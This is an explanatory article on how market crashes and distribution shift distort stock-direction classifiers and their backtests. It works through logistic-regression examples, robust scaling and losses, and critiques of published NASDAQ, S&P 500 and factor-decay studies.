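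A contiguous crash affects fewer examples than the same number of scattered crash days would, but it affects each of them much more. With 20-day input windows, the 25 crash days appear in 44 consecutive examples, about 9% of the total. If they were spaced 20 days apart, nearly every example would contain exactly one.

The next distortion comes from the fitting itself. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a rise as $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, and training adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the logistic loss, $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, where $y$ is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. For one example, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is

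$$(p - y)\,x .$$

In the gradient $(p-y)x$, the factor $p-y$ always lies between −1 and 1, but $x$ has no limit. When $p$ is 0.5 and $x$ is measured in percent, a 1% move produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 and a 5% move produces one of 2.5. The gradient for the first layer of a neural network also contains the factor $x$.

For example, suppose today's return $x$, in per cent, is the only input, and the log-odds of a rise tomorrow are $0.1x$ on ordinary days and $-0.1x$ in the crash. When the signal is this weak, each day's weight in the fit is roughly proportional to $x^2$, so the crash gets 57% of the total. The fitted coefficient is about $0.43 \times 0.1 - 0.57 \times 0.1$, or −0.01, which has the wrong sign for 95% of the days. On ordinary days, the correct rule would be right 52% of the time and the fitted rule is right 48%. These are expected values. In a single sample of 500 days,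 the coefficient has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could make it positive or negative.

If the relation had stayed the same in the crash, those 25 days would have been the most useful in the sample, cutting the standard error from 0.09 to 0.06. Statisticians call examples with extreme inputs leverage points. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) distinguishes good leverage points from bad ones, which are generally misclassified and have a large influence on the ordinary fit. If the model already classifies an extreme input correctly and confidently, $p-y$ is close to zero and the example has almost no pull on the fit. Most extreme inputs may therefore do little harm in a task with well-separated classes, such as telling a sound bearing from a badly worn one. A market classifier's probabilities stay near 0.5, so almost every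 extreme day has a strong pull on the fit, whether or not the prediction was right.

The crash also changes the class frequencies, though usually by little. If rises follow 55% of ordinary days and 40% of crash days, the overall share of "up" labels falls only to 54.25%. The effect can be larger with 20-day-ahead labels, because the crash then affects the labels of 44 days. If all of those become "down", the share of "up" labels drops to 50%, and a model that had been biased towards "up" loses that bias.

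### In the validation window

An anomalous period in the validation set doesn't affect the fitted weights, but it can distort the analyst's choices, such as which model to use. Suppose model A is right on 122 of 225 ordinary validation days and 10 of 25 crash days, while model B is right on 119 and 15. B wins by 134 to 132, although A did better on ordinary days, which will make up most of the future. B leads only because it was right on five more crash days, and a difference of five out of 25 could easily be luck.

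The crash counts for even more if the analyst compares losses instead of counting correct answers. With a coefficient of 0.1, the loss on a wrong answer is 0.74 after a 1% move and 1.31 after a 10% move. Doubling the coefficient raises these losses to 0.80 and 2.13. Many networks train until the validation loss stops falling. If the model is mostly wrong during the crash, the larger losses there make the validation loss start rising much earlier than it would on ordinary days, and training stops too early. If the model happens to be right there, training runs too long.

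Thresholds and other settings carry the same risk. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) flags market stress by counting loops in a geometric representation of recent returns, with a decision threshold chosen on data from 2003 to 2006. The AUC was 0.818 on windows starting in 2007–2010 and 0.515, about chance, in the market decline of 2022. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a better threshold would not have raised the 2022 figure. The paper offers two explanations, both consistent with the results. The stress of 2022 may have arisen differently from that of 2008, or the scale for counting loops, which the researchers fixed on data from around the 2008 crisis, may not have suited a different level of volatility.

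### In the test window

A crash in the test window doesn't change the fitted model, but it distorts the estimate of the model's accuracy. A classifier that is right on 54% of ordinary days and 44% of crash days scores 53.5% on a 500-day test that includes 25 crash days, but 51.5% on a 100-day test that includes the same 25. Both scores understate its accuracy in a calm year and overstate its accuracy in a similar crash.

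Reporting the two kinds of day separately is more informative, but it shows how little evidence there is. With 25 independent days, the standard error is 10 percentage points. Retraining the model from several random starting points does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same crash. *FinRegimeBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that identify market regimes, includes a simulated market that switches between calm, stress and recovery. It trains each of 13 methods five times and notes that the five runs are not independent replications, because they share one simulated series.

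### In the deployment window

If the model was trained on a calm period, it has to extrapolate during the crash. After scaling by a standard deviation of 1%, a 10% fall becomes an input of −10, while most training inputs were between −3 and 3. A logistic model applies the same linear function to this input as to any other. With a coefficient of 0.1, it predicts a 27% chance of a rise, which is far more confident than almost any prediction it made in training. A decision tree gives the same prediction as for its most extreme training inputs. In both cases, the prediction depends on the form of the model because there was no training data in that range.

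*Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) tests classification on 23 datasets with clean training data and mildly corrupted test data. The corruptions include noise, spikes of five standard deviations on 0.5% of time points, and missing segments. With five labelled examples per class, they lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.7 points for OTISv2, an encoder network that turns a series into features, and by 0.1 to 4.0 points for OTIS-128M, another encoder. Three datasets accounted for 85% of OTISv2's additional relative loss under noise, so the average is a poor guide to any one application.

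A forecasting model should ignore a surge that ends before the forecast period and respond to one that continues into it, but the two can look alike at the moment of prediction. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, examined this problem in forecasts of cash demand at ATMs. They trained models on normal data and then added artificial surges to the test data. The mean absolute error of one network, TimesNet, rose from 0.232 on normal data to 0.276 when the surge affected only the input window, and to 0.369 when it continued into the forecast period.

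### The comparison with data poisoning

*A Multi-criteria Approach* compares the mismatch between windows to inadvertent data poisoning, citing *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). In that paper's setting, an attacker knows the clean training data and the training procedure, and adds a chosen share of harmful examples. On a collection of film reviews, an attack that added 3% raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23%. A crash is similar in that a small share of incompatible examples has a large influence on the fit.

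Results on data poisoning describe something close to the worst case, because an attacker searches for the most damaging examples that will get past the defences. Data from a market crash are not chosen to do damage, so a crash of the same size will usually do less harm. Crash data are also genuine and correctly labelled.

The most important difference between poisoned data and data from a crash is that a crash may recur after deployment. Steinhardt and colleagues measure error on clean data, so removing every poisoned example is always right. Removing crash data takes away examples the model needs if another crash occurs, so whether to remove it depends on the deployment period. In the NASDAQ data of *A Multi-criteria Approach*, the suspect portion is the calmer period before the pandemic, because the model had to work during the pandemic. That portion covers more than half of the training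 months, so the analogy with a small amount of poisoned data is weaker here.

Part of the poisoning theory applies here. Its guarantees assume that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model, and the 25 crash days clearly violate that assumption. The theory also explains why filters fail when they rely on statistics computed from contaminated data. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, Steinhardt and colleagues removed points far from the centre of their class. None of the attacks they considered raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data, when the defender knew the true centres, but an attack raised it to 40% when the defender estimated them from the poisoned data.

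The 500-day example shows a milder version of this problem. If the analyst removes returns more than three pooled standard deviations from zero, the cut-off is 4.45% and the filter catches about 9 of the 25 crash days. With the standard deviation of the ordinary days, the cut-off is 3% and the filter catches about 14. Either way, it removes the largest moves and leaves the rest of the crash in the training data.

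### Contamination experiments

Direct experiments on time-series classifiers are few, and the closest ones scatter outliers through the data instead of inserting one long run. Motamedi, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Robot Arm Action Recognition*, classified which of nine squares on a board a robot arm had moved to, using the tracked positions of its joints. They added spikes at the highest or lowest value in the data, at densities from 10% to 50%. They compared a transformer, a small convolutional network (CNN), and Rocket, which passes each series through many random filters and classifies the results. At a density of 10%, the accuracies in per cent were:

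| Model | No spikes | Training only | Test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.2 | 89.0 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Rocket | 95.6 | 73.5 | 34.4 | 78.3 |
| CNN | about 98 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 95.6 |

Spikes in the training data alone lowered scores by about 2.5 to 22 points, depending on the model. Spikes in the test data alone lowered all three models' scores by more. When the test data contained spikes, training on spikes helped Rocket and the CNN. At a spike density of 50%, the CNN scored 31.3% after training on clean data and 89.6% after training on data with spikes. This supports keeping some anomalous data in the training set when the anomaly may return, although the transformer gained nothing from it at a density of 10%.

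The dataset had only 50 recordings per class, and in one test a transformer scored 3.5 points higher on noisy data than on clean data, so differences of that size may be chance. Motamedi and colleagues also blanked out blocks of the series, which is closer to a contiguous fault, although blank blocks lack the extreme values of a crash. At the lowest level of blanking, applying it only to the training data lowered Rocket's score to 79.2% and left the CNN's unchanged.

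Wrong labels damage a classifier in a different way. *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) randomly changed 10% or 20% of the training labels in four datasets. Its baseline was a nearest-neighbour classifier with a distance measure that allows for stretching in time. On heartbeat data, the baseline scored 83.5% with 10% wrong labels and 74.2% with 20%. Grouping similar series and using each group's majority label raised the scores to about 91% and 90%. This works because most neighbours of a wrongly labelled series are correctly labelled. In a crash, neighbouring examples change together, so a majority vote among them may confirm the crash pattern.

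Anomaly detection, in which a model marks unusual points in a series, provides some evidence that contiguity matters. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) corrupted training labels either at scattered points or in continuous blocks. The blocks impaired detection of where anomalies begin and end more than the scattered points did. Once blocks covered about 3–5% of the data, supervised detectors did worse at this than a method that uses no labels. By other measures, the paper's own detector stayed ahead of that method with blocks covering up to 10% of the data.

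Detectors that learn only what normal data look like can perform much worse when a few anomalies enter their training data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), adding 1% of randomly chosen anomalies to the training data reduced the F1 score of four detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found.) All four had been among the five best on clean data. A likely reason is that several of them judge a point by its nearest training examples, so one stored anomaly makes similar ones look normal.

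*COMET* (2026) describes a detector that averages distances over several neighbours. It maintained its performance on four of five datasets when up to 25% of the training time steps were anomalous, some in runs of 20. Those anomalies were fairly mild, each shifting a fifth of the variables by three standard deviations. The share of anomalous time steps alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance will suffer.

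In forecasting experiments, the damage from outliers depends on the model and on where the outliers fall in the input window. In *Accurate and Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Offline Clustering* (2025), PatchTST's error rose sharply when outliers replaced about 6% of training points, while the error of the paper's own model, FOCUS, which matches segments to typical patterns, rose sharply at about 10%. *RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) varied the position of the outliers within the input window. On electricity data, shifting 20% of the points left the mean absolute error at 0.182 when the outliers were at the start of the window, but raised it to 0.219 when they were at the end. If the same holds for classifiers that rely on recent values, a crash day would do the most harm when it is at the end of the input window, and less as it moves back toward the start.

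Ekstrand and colleagues tested the condition most like a crash by shifting whole segments of the training data. On road traffic data, this raised the mean absolute error of two robust forecasting methods by 5% to 18% on clean test data. Anomalous test data raised one method's error far more. After clean training, its error rose from 0.19 to 0.86 when a shift ran from the input into the forecast period. After contaminated training, the error under the same shift was almost the same, at 0.87.

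### Robust scaling and robust losses

Robust scaling replaces the mean with the median $Q_2$ and the standard deviation with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data:

$$x' = \frac{x - Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

For normally distributed returns, the interquartile range is 1.35% on the 475 ordinary days and 1.41% on all 500, an increase of 5%, compared with 48% for the standard deviation. The crash inflates the interquartile range more when it takes up more of the window. If the 25 crash days fell in a training window of only 100 days, the interquartile range would be 30% larger than on ordinary days. *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* (2025) finds a similar upward bias in another robust measure of spread, and shows that the median also shifts when most outliers lie on one side, as they may in a crash.

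Robust scaling also leaves the extremes in place. *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (2025), which deals with data from fusion experiments, notes that the scaled values have no upper or lower limit. Dividing all returns by the same number preserves their ratios, so a 5% move still affects the weights five times as much as a 1% move.

Robust losses limit how much any one example can add to the total. Akhtar, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Broad Learning System with Wave Loss for Classification under Data Uncertainty*, tested one on tabular data. They compared ordinary squared error with a loss that levels off as the error grows, and turned between 5% and 20% of training examples into outliers. Accuracies in per cent were:

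| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 5% outliers | 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Squared | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Blood | Bounded | 82.9 | 80.4 | 72.5 |
| Horse colic | Squared | 86.1 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| Horse colic | Bounded | 85.8 | 85.0 | 76.2 |

The bounded loss slowed the decline but did not stop it. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward the bounded loss, because Akhtar and colleagues report each model's best score over all the settings they tried, and the bounded loss has two parameters of its own, with 33 combinations.

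For forecasting, Cheng and colleagues prove that absolute error resists certain outliers in the values to be predicted, as long as these make up less than half of the data, whereas squared error does not. Minimising absolute error amounts to estimating a median, which a minority of extreme values can barely move. A classifier's labels cannot be extreme, because each day is either "up" or "down". Its outliers are in the inputs, where robust losses protect much less. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) distinguishes between these two kinds of outlier for regression. *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024) proves that an extreme input can still have unlimited influence on a robust form of logistic regression.

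The proof uses increasingly extreme inputs to which the model still assigns a probability of one half. The loss on such an example is only 0.69, the same as on any uncertain day, so capping the loss has no effect on it. Most crash days also combine extreme inputs with a probability near one half, because a market classifier's probabilities seldom move far from that value.

The alternative is to limit the inputs. Some robust estimators give less weight to examples with large inputs, and *Robust estimation for functional logistic regression models* (2023) extends this weighting to inputs that are whole curves. A simpler method is clipping, which replaces every return above 3% with 3% and every return below −3% with −3%. In the 500-day example, clipping cuts the crash's share of the variance from 57% to 25% and changes the fitted coefficient from −0.01 to about 0.03, which has the right sign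 for ordinary days. But clipping also gives a 4% fall and a 12% fall the same input value, and the difference between them may matter most in the next crash.

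## Tests on market data that span a crash

The 500-day example assumed that the relation between returns and labels reversed during the crash. Backtests on real prices can show whether older data worsen a classifier's predictions. But the results are hard to interpret because each crash is a single short episode, and a classifier can do poorly in a backtest for several reasons besides distribution shift.

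### The NASDAQ experiment

Hafiz, Broekaert, La Torre and Swain tested the question directly in *A Multi-criteria Approach to Evolve Sparse Neural Architectures for Stock Market Forecasting* (2021). Their networks predict whether the NASDAQ index will close higher tomorrow than today, using some of 68 features computed from past prices and trading volumes. They divided the data into four windows:

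| Period | Name in the study | Use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 – December 2018 | Pre-COVID | Depends on the scenario |
| January 2019 – August 2020 | Within-COVID | Training |
| August 2020 – January 2021 | Test | Choosing between networks |
| January – May 2021 | Hold-out | Final evaluation |

Because the "test" data guide the choice of network, they are really a validation window. The hold-out data played no part in the search.

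The search chooses the features, the number of hidden layers (one or two), and the size and type of each layer. It works on 30 candidate networks at a time and moves each one towards the choices that have worked best so far. A run stops after 6,000 evaluations. In each evaluation, the program trains the candidate several times from different starting points, averages its results and computes

$$J = \theta_E E + \theta_C C + P,$$

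where lower is better. $E$ is the error rate on the validation window, and $C$ is the network's complexity, averaged from the shares of the available features, layers and neurons that it uses. The weights $\theta_E$ and $\theta_C$ set the balance between the two. $P$ is a penalty for networks with an MCC below 0.2 on the validation window, which discourages those that always answer "up".

Under full training, the program fits each network's weights to both the pre-COVID and the within-COVID data. Under split training, it fits them to the within-COVID data alone and uses the pre-COVID data only in the penalty. Under split training, a network also loses points if its MCC on 2017–2018 is below 0.2 or its error rate on those years is above 44%. This is meant to keep any useful information in the older data without letting those data influence the weights.

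Hafiz and his co-authors ran 20 searches per scenario for each of three settings of the weights. Hold-out accuracies in per cent were:

| Weight on error, $\theta_E$ | Mean, full | Mean, split | Best network, full | Best network, split | p-value for the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 50.1 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 0.002 |

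Split training did better than full training in every comparison. The mean MCC was between 0.02 and 0.04 under split training and within 0.005 of zero under full training. The paper infers that the market's different behaviour before the pandemic harmed the weight estimates.

### Why the inference is weak

The within-COVID data contain the 2020 crash, so both scenarios use it in training. The experiment therefore compares older data with recent data and cannot show what happens when a crash enters or leaves the training window. The name "within-COVID" is also misleading, because about two-thirds of that window comes before the crash began in February 2020. The pre-COVID data end with the sharp fall of December 2018, which the paper lists as an anomaly.

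Split training also differs from full training in two ways at once. It removes the older data from the fit, and it requires each candidate network to do well on roughly 500 additional days from 2017 and 2018 that it was not fitted to. Full training compares thousands of candidates on only about 100 validation days, which makes it easy to pick a network that was merely lucky. The much larger validation set in split training could therefore improve the choice of network even if the market had never changed.

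Separating the two effects would take a third group of searches that fit only the later data and have no constraint. The closest comparison in the study is a set of networks sized by published rules of thumb. Trained on the later data alone with all 68 features, they scored between 51.0% and 51.7%, near the split-training average. This slightly favours the view that the improvement came from leaving out the older data. But these networks had different designs from those in the full-training group, and the gap is about one percentage point.

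The constraint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the periods conflict. A network that satisfies it has learned from 2019–2020 and predicts at least 56% of days in 2017–2018 correctly. If that accuracy reflects skill, the same relation held in both periods, but if it came from luck in a long search, the constraint extracted little useful information from the older data.

The p-values compare 20 search runs with 20 others, all scored on the same hold-out days. A low p-value means that repeating the searches would probably give the same ranking on those days, but it doesn't show whether split training would perform better on other days.

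With roughly 100 hold-out days, a single network's accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best result, 57.1%, is less than one and a half standard errors above chance. Its MCC of 0.16 is also weak evidence of skill, since the MCC of a network with no skill would vary by about 0.10 around zero.

Averaging over 20 networks removes some of this noise, but not the part that comes from having only one set of days. Suppose the share of networks giving the right answer on a typical day differs between the scenarios by 20 percentage points, in either direction. Over 100 days, the difference in mean accuracy would then have a standard error of two points, which is larger than the observed differences of 1.2 to 1.9 points.

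When the researchers replaced their search method with a standard genetic algorithm, keeping split training and equal weights, the best network scored 52.0% on the hold-out window instead of 57.1%. The best networks under full and split training differed by about the same amount. The results in *A Multi-criteria Approach* are thus consistent with harm from older data, but they are weak evidence for it.

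### The follow-up papers

The journal version, published in *Annals of Operations Research* in 2024, has a more cautious abstract. It now describes the pre-COVID data as "possibly partially conflicting", and it replaces the earlier claim of "better generalization capabilities" with the claim that the networks are comparatively efficient and parsimonious.

Hafiz, Broekaert and colleagues (2023) extended the method to the NYSE and S&P 500 indexes in *Co-evolution of neural architectures and features for stock market forecasting*. They reported better generalisation than with conventional network design, but did not compare full with split training.

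In *Evolution of Neural Architectures for Financial Forecasting*, Hafiz, Broekaert and Swain (2023) compared pre-crisis and crisis-period data for both the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. They used two search algorithms and treated accuracy on the pre-crisis data as a separate goal instead of a penalty. They concluded that the pre-crisis data were incompatible with the crisis-period data and that analysts should choose retraining windows carefully.

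Their pandemic windows have the same dates as in the 2021 study, so the new evidence comes from the 2008 windows. For 2008, the pre-crisis data run from March 2005 to December 2006, the crisis training data from January 2007 to July 2009, and the hold-out data from May 2010 to May 2011. This hold-out window has about 270 trading days, which reduces the standard error to three points.

But the design has the same limits as before. Both scenarios train on the crash of autumn 2008, only split training gets the additional check on pre-crisis data, and the final evaluation comes well after the worst of the crisis. Agreement between the two episodes makes a chance result less likely, but doesn't show which feature of split training produced the result.

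### A crash screen tested on three crises

A model can also learn from one crisis and then face another. *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress*, the loop-counting study from July 2026, tested this on the S&P 500. Its input windows are 500 trading days long, and the label is positive if there is a fall of more than 10% within 90 days. (The classification results use an ordinary computer's loop counts, not a quantum estimate.)

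| Data | AUC, loop count | AUC, recent volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Training, windows starting 2003–2006 | 0.943 | 0.905 |
| Test, windows starting 2007–2010 | 0.818 | 0.652 |
| COVID shock, 2020 | 0.009 | – |
| Market decline, 2022 | 0.515 | – |

The AUC of 0.818 comes from 64 input windows, of which 10 were positive. At the threshold chosen in training, the screen raised about 36 alarms, including all 10 positives. The study reports a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.91 for the AUC but describes it as optimistic, because the calculation treats the windows as independent even though neighbouring ones share 492 of their 500 days.

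The same overlap undermines the split between training and test data. The table dates each input window by its first day, and each window covers 500 trading days, or about two years. A window that starts in December 2006 ends around December 2008, so the training set included the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The first test windows are nearly identical to the last training windows. The 0.818 therefore measures how well the screen works on later stages of a crisis that was already in its training data.

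The apparent reversal in the 2020 result may reflect only one drift in the loop count, even though the positive window scored lower in about 99% of pairs of one positive and one negative window. The score changes slowly because each 500-day input window replaces only 8 days of the previous one, and the positive labels from a single crash are bunched together. If the loop count happens to drift downwards towards the crash, the AUC will be close to 0, and if it drifts upwards, the AUC will be close to 1.

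The study lists data from June 2019 to December 2020 for this episode, about 400 trading days, which is too few to fill one 500-day input window. The range it lists for 2022 is even shorter. Either the analysis also used earlier data, or these input windows were built differently.

The study's two explanations for the 2022 failure, a different kind of crisis or an unsuitable scale for counting loops, also apply to 2020. The 2008 crisis built up slowly as stress spread through the market, whereas the 2020 shock came suddenly from outside. The failure is concept drift if the loops track only slow-building crises, but a measurement fault in the model if the scale is wrong. Rescaling the distances separately for each period would help to tell these apart, because it could correct a faulty scale but not a real difference between crises.

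### A trough detector tested through April 2025

Rao and Rojas (2025), in *Predicting Market Troughs*, tested a classifier on a hold-out window that includes the market fall of April 2025. The classifier estimates the probability that a given day is one of the last few before a major low in the S&P 500, rather than predicting the next day's direction. The label depends on later prices, but the inputs use only information available on the day, including option prices, credit spreads and measures of volatility.

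Rao and Rojas trained a linear support vector machine on data from April 2013 to June 2023, a period with five troughs, including March 2020 and October 2022. Its AUC was 0.89 on the hold-out window from July 2023 to June 2025, much better than the crash screen's result outside its own period. However, the hold-out window contains only two troughs, in October 2023 and April 2025. The label covers each trough and the five days before it, so the window has only about a dozen positive days.

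A comparison with simpler models makes the result less clear. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the VIX, an index of expected volatility, exceeded 40 had a lower AUC than the trough detector, at 0.67, but a better Brier score, at 0.014 against 0.017. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Most days are far from a trough, so any model that usually predicts a probability near zero gets a good Brier score. The trough detector's score was near zero for most of the hold-out window and rose around both troughs, the only times the task is difficult.

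Rao and Rojas also looked for shift, with checks like those analysts often use. They found that the distributions of five important inputs overlapped closely between the training and hold-out windows. However, they had already converted every input to its percentile rank over the past 252 trading days. Such ranks tend to have a similar distribution in any period, even if the underlying volatility has doubled, so the close overlap may reflect the conversion rather than a stable market.

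To check for concept drift, they compared which inputs contributed most to the predictions in each half of the hold-out window, and found little change. But the model's weights were fixed, and the contributions depend only on those weights and the inputs, not on the labels. So if the relation between inputs and troughs had reversed halfway through, the ranking of inputs would have been the same.

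### A pattern that faded around 2008

A market pattern can disappear around the time of a crisis without the crisis being the cause. *Predicting Factor Decay* (Lee, November 2026) examined 30 relations between the returns of standard American stock portfolios from 1990 to 2024. The main example is a test of whether yesterday's return on a "value" portfolio, which buys cheap shares and bets against expensive ones, helps predict today's return on a "size" portfolio, which buys small companies and bets against large ones. The study uses regression, but a classifier that predicts the direction of returns would rely on the same kind of relation.

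Lee first sorted the days into three groups with a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved regimes from the returns. On the calmest days before 2008, the previous day's value return explained an additional 2.06% of the variance in the size return (p < $10^{-15}$). On the calmest days after 2008, it explained less than 0.01% (p = 0.73). By itself, this comparison suggests that the financial crisis ended the pattern.

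Lee searched for the most likely date of the break and found June 1998, a decade before the crisis. The next four candidates also fell between 1998 and 2003. In five-year rolling windows, the F statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for the relation, was above 60 in windows ending before 2000 and below 2 in those ending after 2005. On this evidence, the pattern had mostly disappeared before the crisis started. A comparison of the years before and after 2008 would show a large drop for any pattern that faded during the preceding decade.

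The date is uncertain, however, with a 90% interval from 1993 to 2014, and another of Lee's tests suggests a later decline. For that test, Lee estimated the regimes from 1990–1997 alone and applied them to later years. The F statistic on calm days fell from 31.2 in the training period to 9.4 in 1998–2007 and 0.02 in 2008–2024. Lee interprets this as gradual weakening, but F also depends on the number of days, which was 1,137, 221 and 308 in the three periods. For a regression with one added input, these figures imply that the value return explained about 2.7% of the remaining variance in the training period, 4.1% in 1998–2007 and almost nothing after that. The 4.1% estimate is imprecise, but it does not suggest a decline before 2008.

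Lee also tried to establish that the pattern had once been real. With regimes estimated from 1990–1995 data, the relation was significant in two of the three regimes during 1996–2007. With regimes estimated from 1990–2012 data, the main signal did not hold up in 2013–2024. A pattern produced only by overfitting should have failed in both test periods, so Lee concludes that this one existed and then decayed.

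The reasoning is sound, but the test is weaker than it looks because Lee picked this pair of portfolios after screening all 30 and chose the number of regimes using later data. Lee also re-estimated the relation in each period instead of forecasting with old coefficients. The later failure is inconclusive too, because by Lee's calculation the test on calm days in 2013–2024 had only a 31% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

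### Rival explanations for a failed backtest

A weak signal is the simplest alternative to distribution shift as an explanation for poor test accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy is 52% in every period, it will still score below 50% on almost a third of 100-day tests. A test needs 2,500 days, or about ten years of daily data, for 52% to be two standard errors above chance. A crash that lasts 25 or 50 days is far too short, and adding more stock indexes helps less than it seems to because they tend to crash together.

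**Overfitting by repeated search** produces a sharper fall in accuracy. If 1,000 classifiers guess independently at random for 100 days, the best of them will be right about 66% of the time on average. Its expected accuracy over the next 100 days is 50%. If a crash begins between the two periods, it will look as though the crash made a good model fail. Longer tests reduce the problem. Over 2,500 days, the best of the 1,000 would average only about 53%.

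Real searches are less extreme, because the candidates resemble one another and some may have skill. But the number of attempts is often larger than the number of models listed in a paper, because every feature set, label definition, start date and trading rule that someone tried also counts. Rao and Rojas, for instance, simulated trading on their detector's signals over the hold-out window with several holding periods. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, was 0.38 when each position lasted 5 days and 2.03 when it lasted 12. They presented this as a sensitivity test, which is a fair use of it. Adopting the 12-day rule because of its higher Sharpe ratio would turn the hold-out window into a validation window.

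Traders can also remove a pattern by using it. If many investors know that the index tends to rise on the day after a certain signal, they buy as soon as the signal appears. The price then rises at once, and little of the next day's gain remains. McLean and Pontiff (2016), whose work Lee cites, found that returns from market anomalies decline after publication, and attributed the decline to such trading. This is still concept drift, so it conflicts only with the claim that a crash caused the change. The cause matters in practice because a pattern that a crash interrupted may return, but one that traders removed probably will not while they continue to exploit it.

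Decay caused by trading is easy to confuse with overfitting. Among Lee's 30 relations, initial strength was the best predictor of decay, with the strongest relations the most likely to fade. Profitable patterns might well attract the most traders, whose trading would weaken them. But the strongest results in any search are also the most likely to owe part of their strength to luck, and these would weaken in new data even if nobody traded on them. Lee describes the finding as regression to the mean, but seven cases of decay are too few to separate the two causes.

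### A design that separates the explanations

An analyst can distinguish most of these explanations by training one model on data from before a suspected change and another on the same number of days from after it. Each model needs its own unused test days. The comparison predicts a different set of results for each explanation:

| Explanation | Old model, unused old days | Old model, new days | New model, later new days |
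|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern changed | Above chance | At or below chance | Above chance |
| Traders removed the pattern | Above chance | At chance | At chance |
| The search fitted noise | At chance | At chance | At chance |

A weak but stable signal would give accuracy slightly above chance in all three columns, but accuracy on short windows would vary enough that the results could resemble any row. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the uncertainty from blocks of neighbouring days, because single days are not independent. Testing the old model again after the crash can help identify a temporary anomaly. If its accuracy recovers without retraining, the old relation has returned.

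A pattern can vanish for reasons other than trading, so the second row does not prove that traders were responsible. If the pattern was published, dates can help identify the cause, since there is usually a gap between the end of the original study's data and its publication. A fall in accuracy during this gap points to overfitting, because outsiders did not yet know about the pattern. A further fall after publication points to trading. The evidence is strongest for a group of patterns published in different years, so that no single crash coincides with all the publication dates.

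An analyst can measure how much a search overfits by repeating the whole search on artificial data with no pattern, made for example by shuffling the labels in the training and validation windows. The best validation score on this data shows how high a score can arise by chance. The repeated search must include every choice of features and settings, because repeating only the final training step would leave out most of the selection.

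The other safeguard is to test a placebo date, which for the NASDAQ experiment would mean moving all four windows to calmer years and repeating the same searches. If split training still beat full training by one or two percentage points, the pandemic would not be needed to explain the original result. If the advantage appeared only when the windows spanned a crash, and held across several crashes, the case for incompatible data would be much stronger.

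## Time-ordered tests outside finance

A market classifier beats chance by so little that it is hard to tell from a few hundred test days whether its accuracy has fallen. Classifiers of photographs, hospital records or muscle signals are often right 80% or 90% of the time, so the effect of time is much easier to measure. Researchers in these fields mostly use a form of walk-forward testing in which they score each model separately on every later period, not only the next one.

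### Reading a drift matrix

The results fit in a table called a drift matrix, with a row for each training date and a column for each test period. In this invented example, the entries are accuracies in per cent:

| Trained up to | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| 2022 | 89 | 88 | 84 |
| 2023 | 89 | 87 | 86 |

The diagonal (90, 88, 86) gives the accuracy on examples held out from training, taken from the last period of the training window. Entries to its right are for periods after training, and entries to its left are for earlier periods within the training window. The first row shows that the model trained up to 2021 loses 12 points in two years. The last column shows that newer training data raises accuracy on 2023 from 78% to 86%.

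Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, summarise each matrix by its decay, the average of the diagonal minus the average of all entries to its right. In the example, that is 88 minus 82, or 6 points. They trained 21 models to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013. Five of the models show the pattern, with accuracies in per cent averaged over all training dates:

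| Model | Within training period | Later years | Decay | Share of margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| Small plain network | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

The plain network treats the image as a list of pixels. The frozen models are networks already trained on large image collections, and Holzinger and Colletti fitted only a linear classifier to the models' outputs.

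The models that were most accurate within the training period lost the most accuracy points afterwards. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to convolutional and residual networks picking up small, informative details, such as the area around the eyes, which become outdated fastest as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They add that network size and design are partly confounded, because the smallest networks of several types also lost less accuracy than the larger ones.

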